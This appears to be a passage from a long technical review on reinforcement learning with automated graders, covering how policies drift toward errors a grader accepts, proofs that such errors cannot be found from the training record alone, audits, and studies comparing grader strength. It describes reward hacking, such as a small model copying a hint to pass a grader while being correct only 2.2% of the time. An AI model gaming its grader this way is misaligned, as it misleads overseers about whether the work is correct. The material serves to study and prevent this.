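In the simplest case, there is one prompt with one output of each kind. The policy stores a number, called a logit, for each output, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Leakage is then always −1 and |s_A − s_C|² is always 2, so the condition becomes −1 + 2q > 0, or q > 1/2. The more common accepted output therefore becomes more likely relative to the other.

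The paper gives the equations for this case, but the numbers here are a separate illustration. The probabilities start at 0.2 for the correct output, 0.1 for the accepted error and 0.7 for the rejected output, which makes q 33.3%. A step of size 1 adds 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 to the correct output's logit and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 to the accepted error's, and subtracts 0.21 from the rejected output's. The new probabilities are about 0.254, 0.119 and 0.627, so q falls to 31.8%. If the first two starting probabilities are swapped, the accepted error's logit increases more, and q rises from 66.7% to 68.2%.

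Correctness still rises at first in the swapped case, because both accepted outputs take probability from the rejected one. The table shows what happens in that case as training continues, with all figures in per cent.

| Accepted in total | Correct | Accepted-wrong | Hacked share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 66.7 |
| 51.9 | 14.8 | 37.1 | 71.4 |
| 74.2 | 17.1 | 57.1 | 77.0 |
| 93.3 | 13.3 | 80.0 | 85.7 |
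| 96.9 | 10.2 | 86.7 | 89.5 |

A developer who tracked only the reward would see steady improvement throughout. One who measured correctness but stopped at the third row would conclude that training had worked. After the third row, the rejected output has little probability left to lose, so the incorrect output that the grader accepts gains probability mainly from the correct one. With further training, correctness approaches zero.

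In the original case, the columns for correct and accepted-wrong outputs are swapped. The accepted error first rises from 10% to about 17%, then falls as the correct output replaces it. So a falling hacked share doesn't guarantee that the policy is writing fewer accepted errors yet.

The threshold of one half is specific to this toy case, because in a real network many outputs depend on the same weights. Moya and colleagues also simulated a policy that chooses among 48 outputs for each of eight prompts, starting with two-thirds accepted. They calculated an initial threshold of one quarter for this policy. Correctness rose along with reward when the hacked share started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%. They then kept the starting share at 30% and changed only the characteristics of the rejected outputs. Depending on the change,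 correctness began to fall early, late or not at all, so the hacked share alone is a poor warning sign.

They found a much larger effect in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, and the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of the answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had first trained the model on equal numbers of correct and copied answers, so the result shows how far a familiar shortcut can spread but gives little idea of how often a model would discover one.

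### What the training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to find the errors a grader accepted by studying the training run alone, even with a complete record of every prompt, output, grade, probability and update.

The proof compares two situations in which the grader gives the same grades. In the first, every output that passes is correct, and in the second, some are wrong. If training starts from the same weights and uses the same random choices, the policy writes the same outputs, receives the same updates and leaves the same record in both. An alarm that depends only on that record goes off in both situations or in neither, so it must be wrong in one of them.

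Knowing that a grader has passed some wrong outputs isn't enough to identify them. If we label each passed output as correct or wrong and then reverse every label, both labellings fit the grader's record equally well, so any guess about a particular output is wrong under one of them. For the same reason, no method is guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct outputs rarer, because an update that does this under one labelling does the opposite under the other. Collecting more grades from the same grader doesn't help.

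The result also applies to common safeguards, such as the penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. This penalty limits how far the policy can move, whether the move is good or bad. If training has made correct outputs more common than they were in the reference copy, the penalty pulls their frequency back towards the old, lower level.

All three proofs assume that any labelling that fits the grades is possible, but in practice many are absurd. For example, anyone who knows the Fibonacci numbers can tell that a Fibonacci function that returns 55 for almost every input is wrong. A monitor with this sort of knowledge may work well. The theorems imply only that the knowledge has to come from outside the grades. The proofs also assume that the grader is fixed and never rejects a correct output, although allowing false rejections would only increase the number of labellings that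 fit the grades.

### Adding audits

An audit establishes whether an output that passed the grader is really correct. Correcting the model by making the errors that audits find less likely can also make correct outputs less likely, because both depend on the same weights. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast the overall pass rate grows, keeping only the part perpendicular to the reward gradient. At any given moment, any probability the correction takes from accepted errors then goes to correct outputs.

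The correction also has to be strong enough to outweigh the pressure towards errors from the reward. If it stays strong enough, and the audits cover every accepted error that the policy might write, then after training for a time T the hacked share satisfies

q(T) ≤ q(0) × e^(−λκT) + [D ÷ (4λκ)] × (1 − e^(−λκT))

Here λ is the strength the developer chooses, κ is a lower limit on how effective the correction remains after the perpendicular step, and D is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors. The influence of the starting share fades, leaving at most D ÷ (4λκ). Doubling λ halves this limit if D and κ stay the same.

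Nobody could audit every possible error in a large run, so the experiments with fewer audits matter more than the bound. In the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised final correctness from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. In a simulation with a small neural network, the correction without the perpendicular step at first made both errors and correct outputs less common. Adding that step made correct outputs more common from the start.

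These conditions were favourable because the audits never made mistakes and the digit task had one obvious shortcut that even a small sample would expose. Rare errors may go uncorrected if no audit reaches them. Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs could also mean hundreds of thousands of audits in a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. Each would need a person or program that can catch errors the grader misses.

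### Does the grader limit what the policy can learn?

The theory lends support to a more general argument that the grader sets a limit on training:

1. In methods such as GRPO, grades affect the policy only through differences between rewards.
2. If a grader cannot detect a difference in quality between two outputs, that difference makes no difference to their expected rewards.
3. The grades therefore give training no systematic tendency to favour the better output because of that quality.
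4. So training cannot reliably select for the quality.

The first premise follows from the formula for the advantage, since adding the same amount to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. The second is close to a definition, but "cannot detect" must be read strictly. A grader that passes 52% of the better outputs and 50% of the worse ones usually misses the difference, but the better outputs still earn slightly more on average, and training could use that with enough attempts. The conclusion therefore covers only differences that don't change the average reward at all.

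The argument is about which differences a grader can detect, so a policy could still become better at a task than its grader. For example, a program that checks factorisations by multiplying can detect a wrong one without being able to factorise anything itself.

A quality that the grader can't detect may also improve as a side effect, because the changes that help an output pass can make it better in other ways. In Moya and colleagues' simulation, the grader gave the same reward to correct outputs and to the errors it accepted. Training still favoured the correct outputs when the hacked share was 10%, but it favoured the errors when the share was 50%. Whether the undetected quality improved depended on the policy's starting point and on how its outputs were related, and the grades didn't show whether it had. The argument therefore shows only that training doesn't select *reliably* for such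 qualities.

A policy can become more accurate than its grader's verdicts if the grader's errors are random. Suppose a grader randomly passes 60% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, so that 40% of its verdicts are mistaken. If each pass earns a reward of 1, a policy that is always right would average 0.6, and any other policy would average less. In principle, enough training could therefore lead to perfect answers. More training doesn't help when the grader makes the same mistake every time. If the tests never include a negative number, a function that fails only on negative numbers always passes and earns the same reward as a function that works.

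## Does a more capable grader train a better model?

A more capable grader should make fewer mistakes, including the repeated ones that extra training can't average away. Researchers can test whether this produces a better policy by changing only the grader and keeping the starting policy, prompts and training method fixed. In the Principia comparison, where the answers were mathematical objects, this improved results by 22 points. Three experiments from 2026 did the same with open-ended answers graded with rubrics. In one, a stronger grader helped a great deal, up to a point. In another it made little difference, and in the third the best policy came from one of the smallest graders.

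### Five graders for the same medical questions

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each of five graders. The prompts were 4,500 conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that has a rubric for every conversation. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes a fault. The grader decides on one criterion at a time whether the response meets it, and then

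reward = sum of the points for the criteria met ÷ sum of all positive points

In one of the paper's examples, the policy has to introduce reinforcement learning. A well-structured explanation earns 3 points, covering the agent, environment and reward earns 6, and confusing the environment with the reward loses 7. A response that does the first two and avoids the third gets a reward of 9/9, or 1. If the grader wrongly marks that response as confusing the environment with the reward, its reward drops to 2/9, or 0.22. The medical rubrics had 11.5 criteria on average, so a training step with 64 prompts and eight outputs for each required nearly 6,000 of these judgments.

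The team also measured how well each grader agreed with experts on 940 criteria. The last two columns of the table give the trained policy's scores on 500 held-out HealthBench conversations and on LLMEval-Med, a separate medical benchmark. GPT-4.1 assigned both sets of scores.

| Grader used in training | Agreement with experts (kappa) | HealthBench-500 | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | – | 23.4 | 48.0 |
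| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.58 | 45.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.74 | 48.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.74 | 56.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 0.80 | 56.6 | 65.8 |

The weakest grader was the policy's own starting model, and training with it still produced about two-thirds of the best improvement on HealthBench. Some of that improvement may be due to the training method, which shows the policy part of the rubric early on and then phases this help out. With Qwen3-32B as the grader, training without the help reached only 52.0. Replacing the weakest grader with the strongest added 11.3 points on HealthBench and 9.2 on LLMEval-Med, which is good evidence that a more capable grader can train a better policy.

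Zhou and colleagues conclude, however, that gains become marginal beyond Qwen3-32B. Using a grader with seven times as many parameters raised the policy's scores by only 0.2 and 0.5 points.

That conclusion may depend on the policy. A stronger policy trained with the same method and Qwen3-32B as the grader reached 61.1, so the test had room for higher scores. Perhaps the three best graders all brought a 7-billion-parameter model close to the highest score it could reach with 4,500 prompts. A stronger policy makes subtler mistakes, and the largest grader might catch more of them.

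The middle of the table is harder to explain. Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts equally often, yet the policies trained with them scored 48.9 and 56.6. With 940 criteria, each kappa has an uncertainty of roughly ±0.04 or 0.05, so the expert test barely distinguishes the four better graders. Yet the policy trained with one of them differed from the other three policies by more than seven points.

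This 7.5-point loss is nearly a quarter of what the policy gained from training with Qwen3-32B, though the paper calls it slight and suggests using Qwen3-30B-A3B to cut grading time per step from 60 seconds to 18. Randomly deleting half the criteria from every rubric lowered the score by a similar amount, 8.3 points. The 7.5-point loss is unlikely to be due to chance, since repeated runs with Qwen3-32B had a standard deviation of 0.4, although it isn't clear whether the team repeated the training or only the evaluation.

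### The same plateau with a larger policy

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) compared three graders on a larger policy, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B. The policy trained on prompts from ordinary conversations, rewritten by a language model to make them easier to grade. The final evaluation used two parts of ArenaHard (difficult user requests) and PLawBench (Chinese legal reasoning), with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

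| Grader used in training | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The policy trained with the smallest grader scored highest on two of the three tests. The policy trained with Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last or joint last on all three, even though Sonnet was also the final judge and might have favoured a policy trained on its own grades. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Sonnet gave higher rewards to longer responses during training, so more of the policy's outputs ran into the length limit. They conclude that a grader's general capability matters less than how reliably it applies a given rubric and how well it uses that rubric to tell better responses from worse ones.

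The result fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. Training improved the policy by only 1.8 to 5.7 points in total, so the graders had little room to differ. On the hard prompts, the policy gained 3.3 points with Qwen3-32B as the grader and 1.8 with Sonnet. The first gain is nearly twice the second, although the scores are almost equal, and a difference this small could be chance.

The *QUBRIC* experiment also doesn't contradict the medical one. Both compared Qwen3-32B with a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family and found little difference. *QUBRIC* had no grader below 32 billion parameters, so it can't show how much worse a weak one would have done. Its rubrics also put the necessary facts into the criteria wherever possible, so the grader needs to know less.

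### A small grader that trained the best policy

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested much smaller graders in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and found a clearer exception. Most of their graders are probes, in which a language model processes a question, an answer and one criterion but writes nothing. A simple classifier then uses the model's internal activations at the last token to estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion. The researchers train only the classifier, using verdicts from GPT-4o as labels. The reward is the weighted average of the probabilities for all the criteria.

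They trained the same policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, on science questions, using probes built on four sizes of Qwen3 as graders. For comparison, they also trained it with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 grading in the ordinary way, by writing a verdict on each criterion. The middle column of the table shows how well each grader matched GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for met and missed criteria, so a grader can't score well by always giving the more common verdict. The last column shows the trained policy's rubric score, as judged by GPT-4o.

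| Grader used in training | Match with GPT-4o on fixed answers (macro-F1) | Policy's score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7B-parameter probe was more accurate than the 0.6B probe and trained a better policy. As probe size increased beyond 1.7B, accuracy kept rising but the policies got worse, and the most accurate grader trained the worst policy. The least accurate grader, the 8B model with written verdicts, trained the second-best policy. The 1.7B probe took 2.3 hours of grading time, compared with 25 hours for the written verdicts.

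Xie and colleagues offer a possible explanation. The larger probes gave the policy's outputs more saturated scores, meaning scores bunched near an end of the scale, so GRPO had smaller score differences within a group to learn from.

The larger probes may also have had too little training data. The macro-F1 figures come from probes trained on answers to 1,000 questions, but the 1.7B probe that graded the policy was trained on only 450 answers, or about 3,400 labelled criteria. The 8B model produces 4,096 activations for each token, so if its probe had the same data, the classifier had more weights than examples. Such a classifier can fit its training labels perfectly and then be overconfident about new answers. In that case the problem would be how the team fitted the larger probes, and more labels might fix it.

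GPT-4o supplied the probes' labels and also scored the policies. This gives every probe an advantage over the written verdicts, because the 8B model never learned from GPT-4o's labels, but it doesn't explain the order of the four probes. The paper gives only one score per grader, so part of that order could be chance. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the answer from the policy trained with the 1.7B probe to the untrained model's in 72 of 100 cases, which confirmed that this training helped. They didn't compare policies trained with different graders in this way.

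### Accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of a grader's verdicts that are correct. Discrimination is how well its scores separate better outputs from worse ones, and GRPO needs this separation among outputs in the same group. One grader can be more accurate than another but discriminate less well.

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and the policy writes four outputs that meet 9, 8, 7 and 6 of them. A lenient grader passes every criterion for every output. Its verdicts are right in 30 of 40 cases (75%), but all four outputs get a score of 1, so the policy learns nothing from them. A strict grader correctly fails every unmet criterion but also wrongly fails three met criteria per output. Its verdicts are right in 28 of 40 cases (70%). Its scores are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which give advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A perfect grader would give the same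 advantages, because the strict grader's errors lower every score by 0.3.

Real graders differ in strictness too. When Zhang and colleagues compared graders with human judgements on 100 verdicts, Qwen3-235B was right 83 times, with 16 false acceptances and one false rejection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 81 times, with one false acceptance and 18 false rejections. Yet the policies trained with these two graders scored within two points of each other on every test. One would expect this if leniency and strictness mostly moved all the scores in a group together. However, the sample was small, and seeing the graders' verdicts may have influenced the annotators.

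Saturated scores can still produce large advantages if they aren't identical, because standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.991, 0.990, 0.990 and 0.989 give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The policy can learn from the tiny differences as well as from large ones if they reflect quality, but if they are noise, the policy gets full-sized updates from noise. Saturation would therefore explain the poor results of the larger probes only if many scores were exactly tied or the remaining differences had little to do with quality.

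A fixed test set can easily miss this. Half the answers in Xie and colleagues' test were reference answers from the original dataset, and the other half came from Qwen3-4B. Distinguishing a reference answer from a small model's attempt is probably easier than ranking several attempts by the same policy at the same question. Shum and colleagues found a similar mismatch between fixed-test results and training results for the two coding graders they compared.

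Sometimes even a perfect grader couldn't separate the outputs because of how the prompt is written. One original question in *QUBRIC* asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A language model told to make it more specific rewrote it to ask for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. The rubric then required the exact figure, and all four sampled answers failed all six criteria. Another version of the question described an Olympic powerlifter with a high test result, and 10 of its 13 criteria separated the answers.

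For this reason, the team kept only prompts with rubrics that the starting policy passed between 20% and 50% of the time. Without this filter, the score on ArenaHard's hard prompts fell from 76.5 to 69.7. Switching among the three graders changed the score on the same prompts by at most 1.5 points. Choosing prompts on which the policy's outputs differed therefore seems to have mattered more than choosing among these graders, though the comparison is rough because the team used a newer evaluation model for the grader experiment.

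### Choosing a grader before training

Few developers can afford a full training run for every candidate grader, so most have to choose one before training. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EAT YOUR PRECISION*, chose theirs by testing graders separately on each judgement their experiments would need. Their reward combines rubric coverage with precision, the share of a response's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, so the grader has to assess individual sentences as well as check criteria.

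The standard was the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 40 responses that the untrained policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave to medical questions. The table shows how strongly each candidate's judgements correlated with that standard. "Threshold" is the decision about how much a sentence must contribute to the rubric to count as necessary.

| Judgement | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-4.1 Mini | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
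|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Meets criterion | 0.591 | 0.606 | 0.639 | 0.735 | 0.719 |
| Better response overall | 0.796 | 0.825 | 0.846 | 0.849 | 0.853 |
| Necessary | 0.348 | 0.563 | 0.447 | 0.575 | 0.534 |
| Factually correct | 0.350 | 0.677 | 0.579 | 0.542 | 0.703 |
| Threshold | 0.679 | 0.688 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.760 |
| Average | 0.553 | 0.672 | 0.644 | 0.696 | 0.714 |

Ryu and colleagues chose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had the highest average. The much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B was better at three of the five judgements and would have ranked first if the average had left out factual correctness. For the two OpenAI open models, the effect of size depended strongly on the judgement. The larger one was hardly better at deciding whether a response met a criterion (0.606 against 0.591), a task in which the criterion tells the grader what to look for. Its correlation for factual correctness,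 which requires knowing the medical facts, was nearly twice as high (0.677 against 0.350).

Even with the same grader, training depended heavily on which judgements the reward included. When the reward covered only the rubric criteria, the average response became nearly four times as long, and a separate judge, GPT-5.4, preferred the trained policy's responses to the untrained model's only 3.1% of the time. When the reward also included precision, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy's responses 68.0% of the time.

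Only the chosen grader was used to train policies, so we don't know whether the runner-up would have done worse. The test used responses from the policy itself, which makes it more relevant than a test on other models' answers. But 40 responses drawn at random from a large set of questions will rarely include two answers to the same question, so the correlations are weak evidence of how well a grader would rank several attempts at the same question.

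### What "capable" means for a grader

For this kind of training, a grader is capable if its scores rank the current policy's outputs correctly on the task at hand. General ability and size can help, as they did on the medical questions up to about 32 billion parameters, but they are poor substitutes for measuring how well the grader ranks outputs. All three experiments gave the grader detailed rubrics. When a grader has to work out for itself what a good output requires, as when judging a large program, more ability could keep helping up to a much higher level.

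A grader's performance also depends on the outputs it judges. When Xie and colleagues added answers from two other model families to the test, the macro-F1 of their 1.7B probe fell from 0.835 to 0.741, although the questions and rubrics stayed the same.

A more direct test would use several outputs from the current policy for each prompt in a sample of the training prompts. The developer could then measure how often the grader gives all the outputs for a prompt the same score, and how often it ranks a pair of outputs in the same order as a more reliable judge, such as an expert. The first measurement isn't enough by itself, because a grader that gave random scores would almost never produce a tie.

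## How can a stronger grader train a weaker model?

If a grader is bad at ranking the current policy's outputs, a developer can train the grader on those outputs. Aggarwal and colleagues tried this later in the study that produced the Principia comparison. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to judge the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, then used its verdicts as the reward for training the smaller model. The smaller model's average score on five mathematics contests rose from 35.2% to 43.4%. They call the method RLLM, for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model.

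### How RLLM works

For mathematics, the procedure has four steps:

1. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, writes 16 answers to each of a set of problems whose answers are too complex for rules to check reliably.
2. GPT-OSS-120B compares each answer with a reference answer and labels it right or wrong. The team kept a balanced set of 18,774 labelled answers.
3. The future grader, Qwen3-32B, reads a problem and one of the answers, reasons in writing, and gives a verdict of 1 or 0. It earns a reward when the verdict matches the label, and GRPO updates its weights.
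4. The policy makes eight attempts at each problem in a set of 3,000, and the trained grader's verdicts are the rewards in an ordinary GRPO run.

Step 3 is itself RLVR, with the grader's verdicts checked against the teacher's labels. The teacher has an easier job than the grader because it only has to match an answer to a reference. The grader learns to judge answers without a reference, so it can later mark problems that have no answer key. The team also trained a second version of the grader that sees the reference.

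Open-ended requests have no right answer to label, so the grader compares outputs. It scores two at a time, each from 0 to 10, and an output's reward is its average score. Because models tend to favour outputs in a particular position, the grader judges every pair in both orders, which takes 56 comparisons for eight outputs. In these experiments, an untrained Qwen3-1.7B graded a policy that started as a copy of the grader. The policy's win rate on ArenaHard's hard prompts rose from 6.4% to 8.5% with paired comparisons, but was only 5.3% when the grader scored each output alone.

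### Results against rules and scalar reward models

Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason at length first. The team trained the policy to answer directly, so that its outputs would fit within the grader's length limit, and tested it in both modes. The scores for direct answers come from *RLLM* (Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues), an earlier account of the same experiments. All figures are percentages.

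| Grader used in training | Contests, long reasoning | Contests, direct answers | Physics, long reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 35.20 | 10.33 | 15.57 |
| AceMath-7B-RM (scalar) | 36.12 | 13.92 | 16.24 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | 35.96 | 17.37 | 16.93 |
| math-verify (rules, with reference answers) | 35.67 | 12.25 | 15.95 |
| Trained Qwen3-32B | 43.41 | 31.30 | 18.75 |
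| Trained Qwen3-32B, with reference answers | 43.24 | 28.29 | 19.36 |

The comparison with math-verify favors the 32B grader because the team chose problems that math-verify can't check reliably. On 3,000 problems that math-verify can check, the policy reached 39.63 when trained with math-verify and 40.87 when trained with the 32B grader and the same reference answers, a difference of about one point. The stronger grader's main advantage is that it makes more problems usable for training.

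The scalar reward models did not have this disadvantage. Skywork scored highest among publicly available models on a leading test of reward models, but it hardly changed the policy's scores with long reasoning.

The direct answers improved most, from 10.33 to 31.30, but that is still below the 35.20 the untrained model scores with long reasoning. Much of this gain may come from the policy learning to write out its working when it answers directly, which it could already do in the other mode. That doesn't explain the eight-point gain with long reasoning.

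### Does the grader have to be much more capable?

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the grader must be substantially more capable than the policy. As evidence, they repeated the grader training with Qwen3-1.7B, which learned to judge its own answers. The table shows how often each grader judged held-out answers correctly, and the average contest score of the policy it trained.

| Grader | Sees reference answer | Judging accuracy | Policy's score |
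|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | No | 56.62 | 38.84 |
| Trained Qwen3-1.7B | No | 56.88 | 37.79 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 70.25 | 41.88 |
| Trained Qwen3-32B | No | 81.12 | 43.41 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 70.62 | 40.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 87.12 | 41.16 |
| Trained Qwen3-32B | Yes | 92.38 | 43.24 |

Training made the large grader much more accurate but left the small one's accuracy unchanged. In one example from the study, the problem asked for a range certain to contain the energy of a chain of 100 quantum spins, using all the information supplied. That information included computed energies, each an upper limit on the true value. The lowest was −44.28, but the policy's range ran up to −44.19. The small grader passed the answer because −44.19 matched a different limit in the problem, while the large one failed it because the computed energies narrowed the range.

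These results are good evidence that a stronger grader helps, but they don't show that the grader must be stronger than the policy. The policy gained 3.6 points when the grader was its own untrained starting model. If half the test answers were right, the grader's 56.62% accuracy means it passed right answers about 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The theory of random errors predicts slow learning from such a grader, which is consistent with the policy's gain.

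Whitehouse and colleagues also report results for a larger policy, Qwen3-8B. Its score rose from 57.74 to 61.75 when it graded itself and to 62.32 with the trained 32B grader, so a grader with four times as many parameters added only 0.6 points. A larger grader is not always better. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is nearly five times the size of Qwen3-1.7B but was a worse grader for the small policy (35.67 against 38.84).

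A more accurate grader didn't always train a better policy either. Reference answers raised the trained grader's accuracy by 11 points, but the policy's score stayed the same. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that even an accurate grader provides no training signal when the policy's attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong. The accuracy figures are uncertain by several points because they appear to come from only 100 answers, each judged eight times.

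Even a clean improvement with a larger grader wouldn't establish that the gap is what matters. If the policy stays fixed, a more capable grader is both better in itself and further ahead of the policy. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a study of when policies start to exploit model graders, argues that separating these explanations takes pairings with similar gaps and different graders. It measures the gap as

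gap = logit(AUC) − logit(accuracy)

where logit(x) is ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), AUC is the chance that the grader scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, and accuracy is how often the policy is right. A grader with an AUC of 0.9 and a policy that is right half the time have a gap of 2.2. So do a grader with an AUC of 0.8 and a policy that is right 31% of the time. If the gap alone matters, the two runs should go about equally well. The RLLM experiments contain no such matched pairs.

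*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a condition that doesn't mention a stronger model at all. Its grader is a frozen copy of the policy's starting model. Suppose the grader picks the better of two outputs. The expected gain in quality is then the grader's skill at ranking multiplied by how much the policy's outputs vary in quality. For answers that are simply right or wrong, this works out as

gain = c(1 − c) × (2q − 1)

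where c is the chance that the policy is right, and q is the chance that the grader picks the right answer when exactly one of the two is right. With c = 0.2 and q = 0.7, the gain is 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.064, so picking raises accuracy from 20% to 26.4%. The gain is positive whenever q is above one half and the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A more capable grader helps by raising q, but a model of the same size can have a q above one half too.

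### Does the grader have to train on the policy's own outputs?

A grader's q depends on whose outputs it is judging, which is the argument for training it on the policy's own. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-32B as a grader on answers from three different models, then using each version to train the same Qwen3-1.7B policy. The policy scored 43.41 with the grader trained on its own answers, 41.08 with the one trained on Llama-3.1-8B's, and 40.41 with the one trained on Qwen3-8B's. The last two scores are below the 41.88 it reached with a grader that had no special training, although each trained grader had become better at judging the kind of answer it was trained on.

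The differences are small, and there is only one policy run for each grader. Much of the difference comes from one contest, HMMT 2024, where the policy scored 33.3% with the on-policy grader and 26.7% with the untrained grader. On the other four contests, the averages were 45.9% and 45.7%, so the benefit of training the grader almost disappears. The on-policy grader still led the two off-policy graders on those four contests by about 1.3 points. The HMMT scores are exact multiples of 1/30, which fits a single attempt at 30 problems better than the average of 16 attempts that the paper describes. If the policy made only one attempt at each problem, two problems account for most of the difference between the on-policy grader and the untrained one.

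The grader was also on-policy only at the start, because it learned from answers the policy wrote before the policy's own training began. It then stayed fixed while the policy changed over as many as 1,000 steps. The experiment therefore supports training a grader on outputs from the model it will grade, but it doesn't test whether updating the grader during the run would help further.

### Passing a strong grader's judgement to a cheap one

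Running a large grader on every output takes a lot of compute, so some developers use it to train a small one. Su and colleagues first did a training run on 40,000 exam questions. Qwen2.5-7B wrote four answers to each question, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked them against short reference answers. They saved all 160,000 verdicts and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to predict them. Because Qwen2.5-7B was improving during the run, the small grader's training data included answers from many stages of training. They then trained new policies on different questions.

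The table shows the policies' accuracy under three training algorithms. REINFORCE and RLOO are similar to GRPO but simpler, and they don't divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. The untrained policy scored 15.0.

| Grader used in training | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules | 24.2 | 26.3 | 22.6 |
| Untrained 7B model | 10.9 | 0.3 | 27.1 |
| 72B teacher | 30.3 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
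| 7B model trained on the teacher's verdicts | 31.2 | 30.0 | 30.3 |

The student grader has a tenth of its teacher's parameters, but it trained policies about as well as the teacher did under two algorithms and better under GRPO. In these runs, each grader's reward was its estimated probability that an answer was right. When the graders gave pass/fail verdicts instead, the policies trained by teacher and student finished within a point of each other under each of the three algorithms, so the student's advantage under GRPO probably comes from its probabilities.

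The untrained 7B grader shows how much can depend on these probabilities. According to Su and colleagues, small models often give a correct answer too low a probability, even when their pass/fail verdict would be right. The same grader did no harm with GRPO, possibly because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group.

The saving can be large, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run needed more than five million grades, over 30 times as many as the 72B teacher supplied. But the small grader saw only the last line of each response and a reference answer that averaged about four words. Su and colleagues leave longer references and full proofs to future work. A 7B model could have much more trouble learning to grade long answers without a reference answer.

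*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese AI company StepFun, applies the idea to longer outputs. StepFun trained a 32-billion-parameter model to search the web and write research reports. Grading one report against its rubric would take dozens of calls to a large model, which costs too much during training. StepFun therefore had a strong model score a collection of reports and explain its scores, and trained a cheaper grader to imitate both. It then trained the cheaper grader further using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

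StepFun observed that rubric quality often affects agreement with human experts more than grader ability does. That would make distillation easier, because a good rubric already contains part of the strong model's knowledge.

Some of the strong model's labels were too unreliable to train the weaker model on. StepFun first used three verdicts for each criterion (fully, partly or not satisfied), but strong models disagreed more with one another and with experts about "partly". StepFun then merged "partly" with "not satisfied" for desirable qualities and with "fully satisfied" for faults. This removes the unreliable labels, but a report that partly meets a requirement now gets no more credit for it than one that ignores it, and a partial fault gets the full penalty.

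### Grades or answers to copy?

A strong model can also help a weaker one by writing answers for it to imitate. A thousand-word worked solution shows the weaker model facts and methods it may never have produced, while a pass/fail grade gives at most one bit of information about something it has already written. But a grade applies to the weaker model's own mistakes, and a model that only copies good solutions gets little practice at recovering from the errors it tends to make.

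Grading usually takes more work from the strong model than writing solutions does. RLLM's runs lasted up to 1,000 steps, with a batch size of 32 and eight attempts per prompt, so the grader may have written as many as 256,000 verdicts. Writing one solution for each of the 3,000 problems would take 3,000 outputs, which a developer could reuse to train other models.

The evidence is mixed on whether a small model learns more from having its own attempts graded or from copying a stronger model's solutions. In the *Agnostics* experiment on Fortran, a small model learned far more from having its attempts graded than from copying Claude Sonnet 4's solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the opposite for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved 72.6% of AIME 2024 problems after copying R1's solutions and 47.0% after reinforcement learning. R1 was far better than the Qwen model at these problems,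 while Sonnet was weak at Fortran, so its solutions were less useful to copy.

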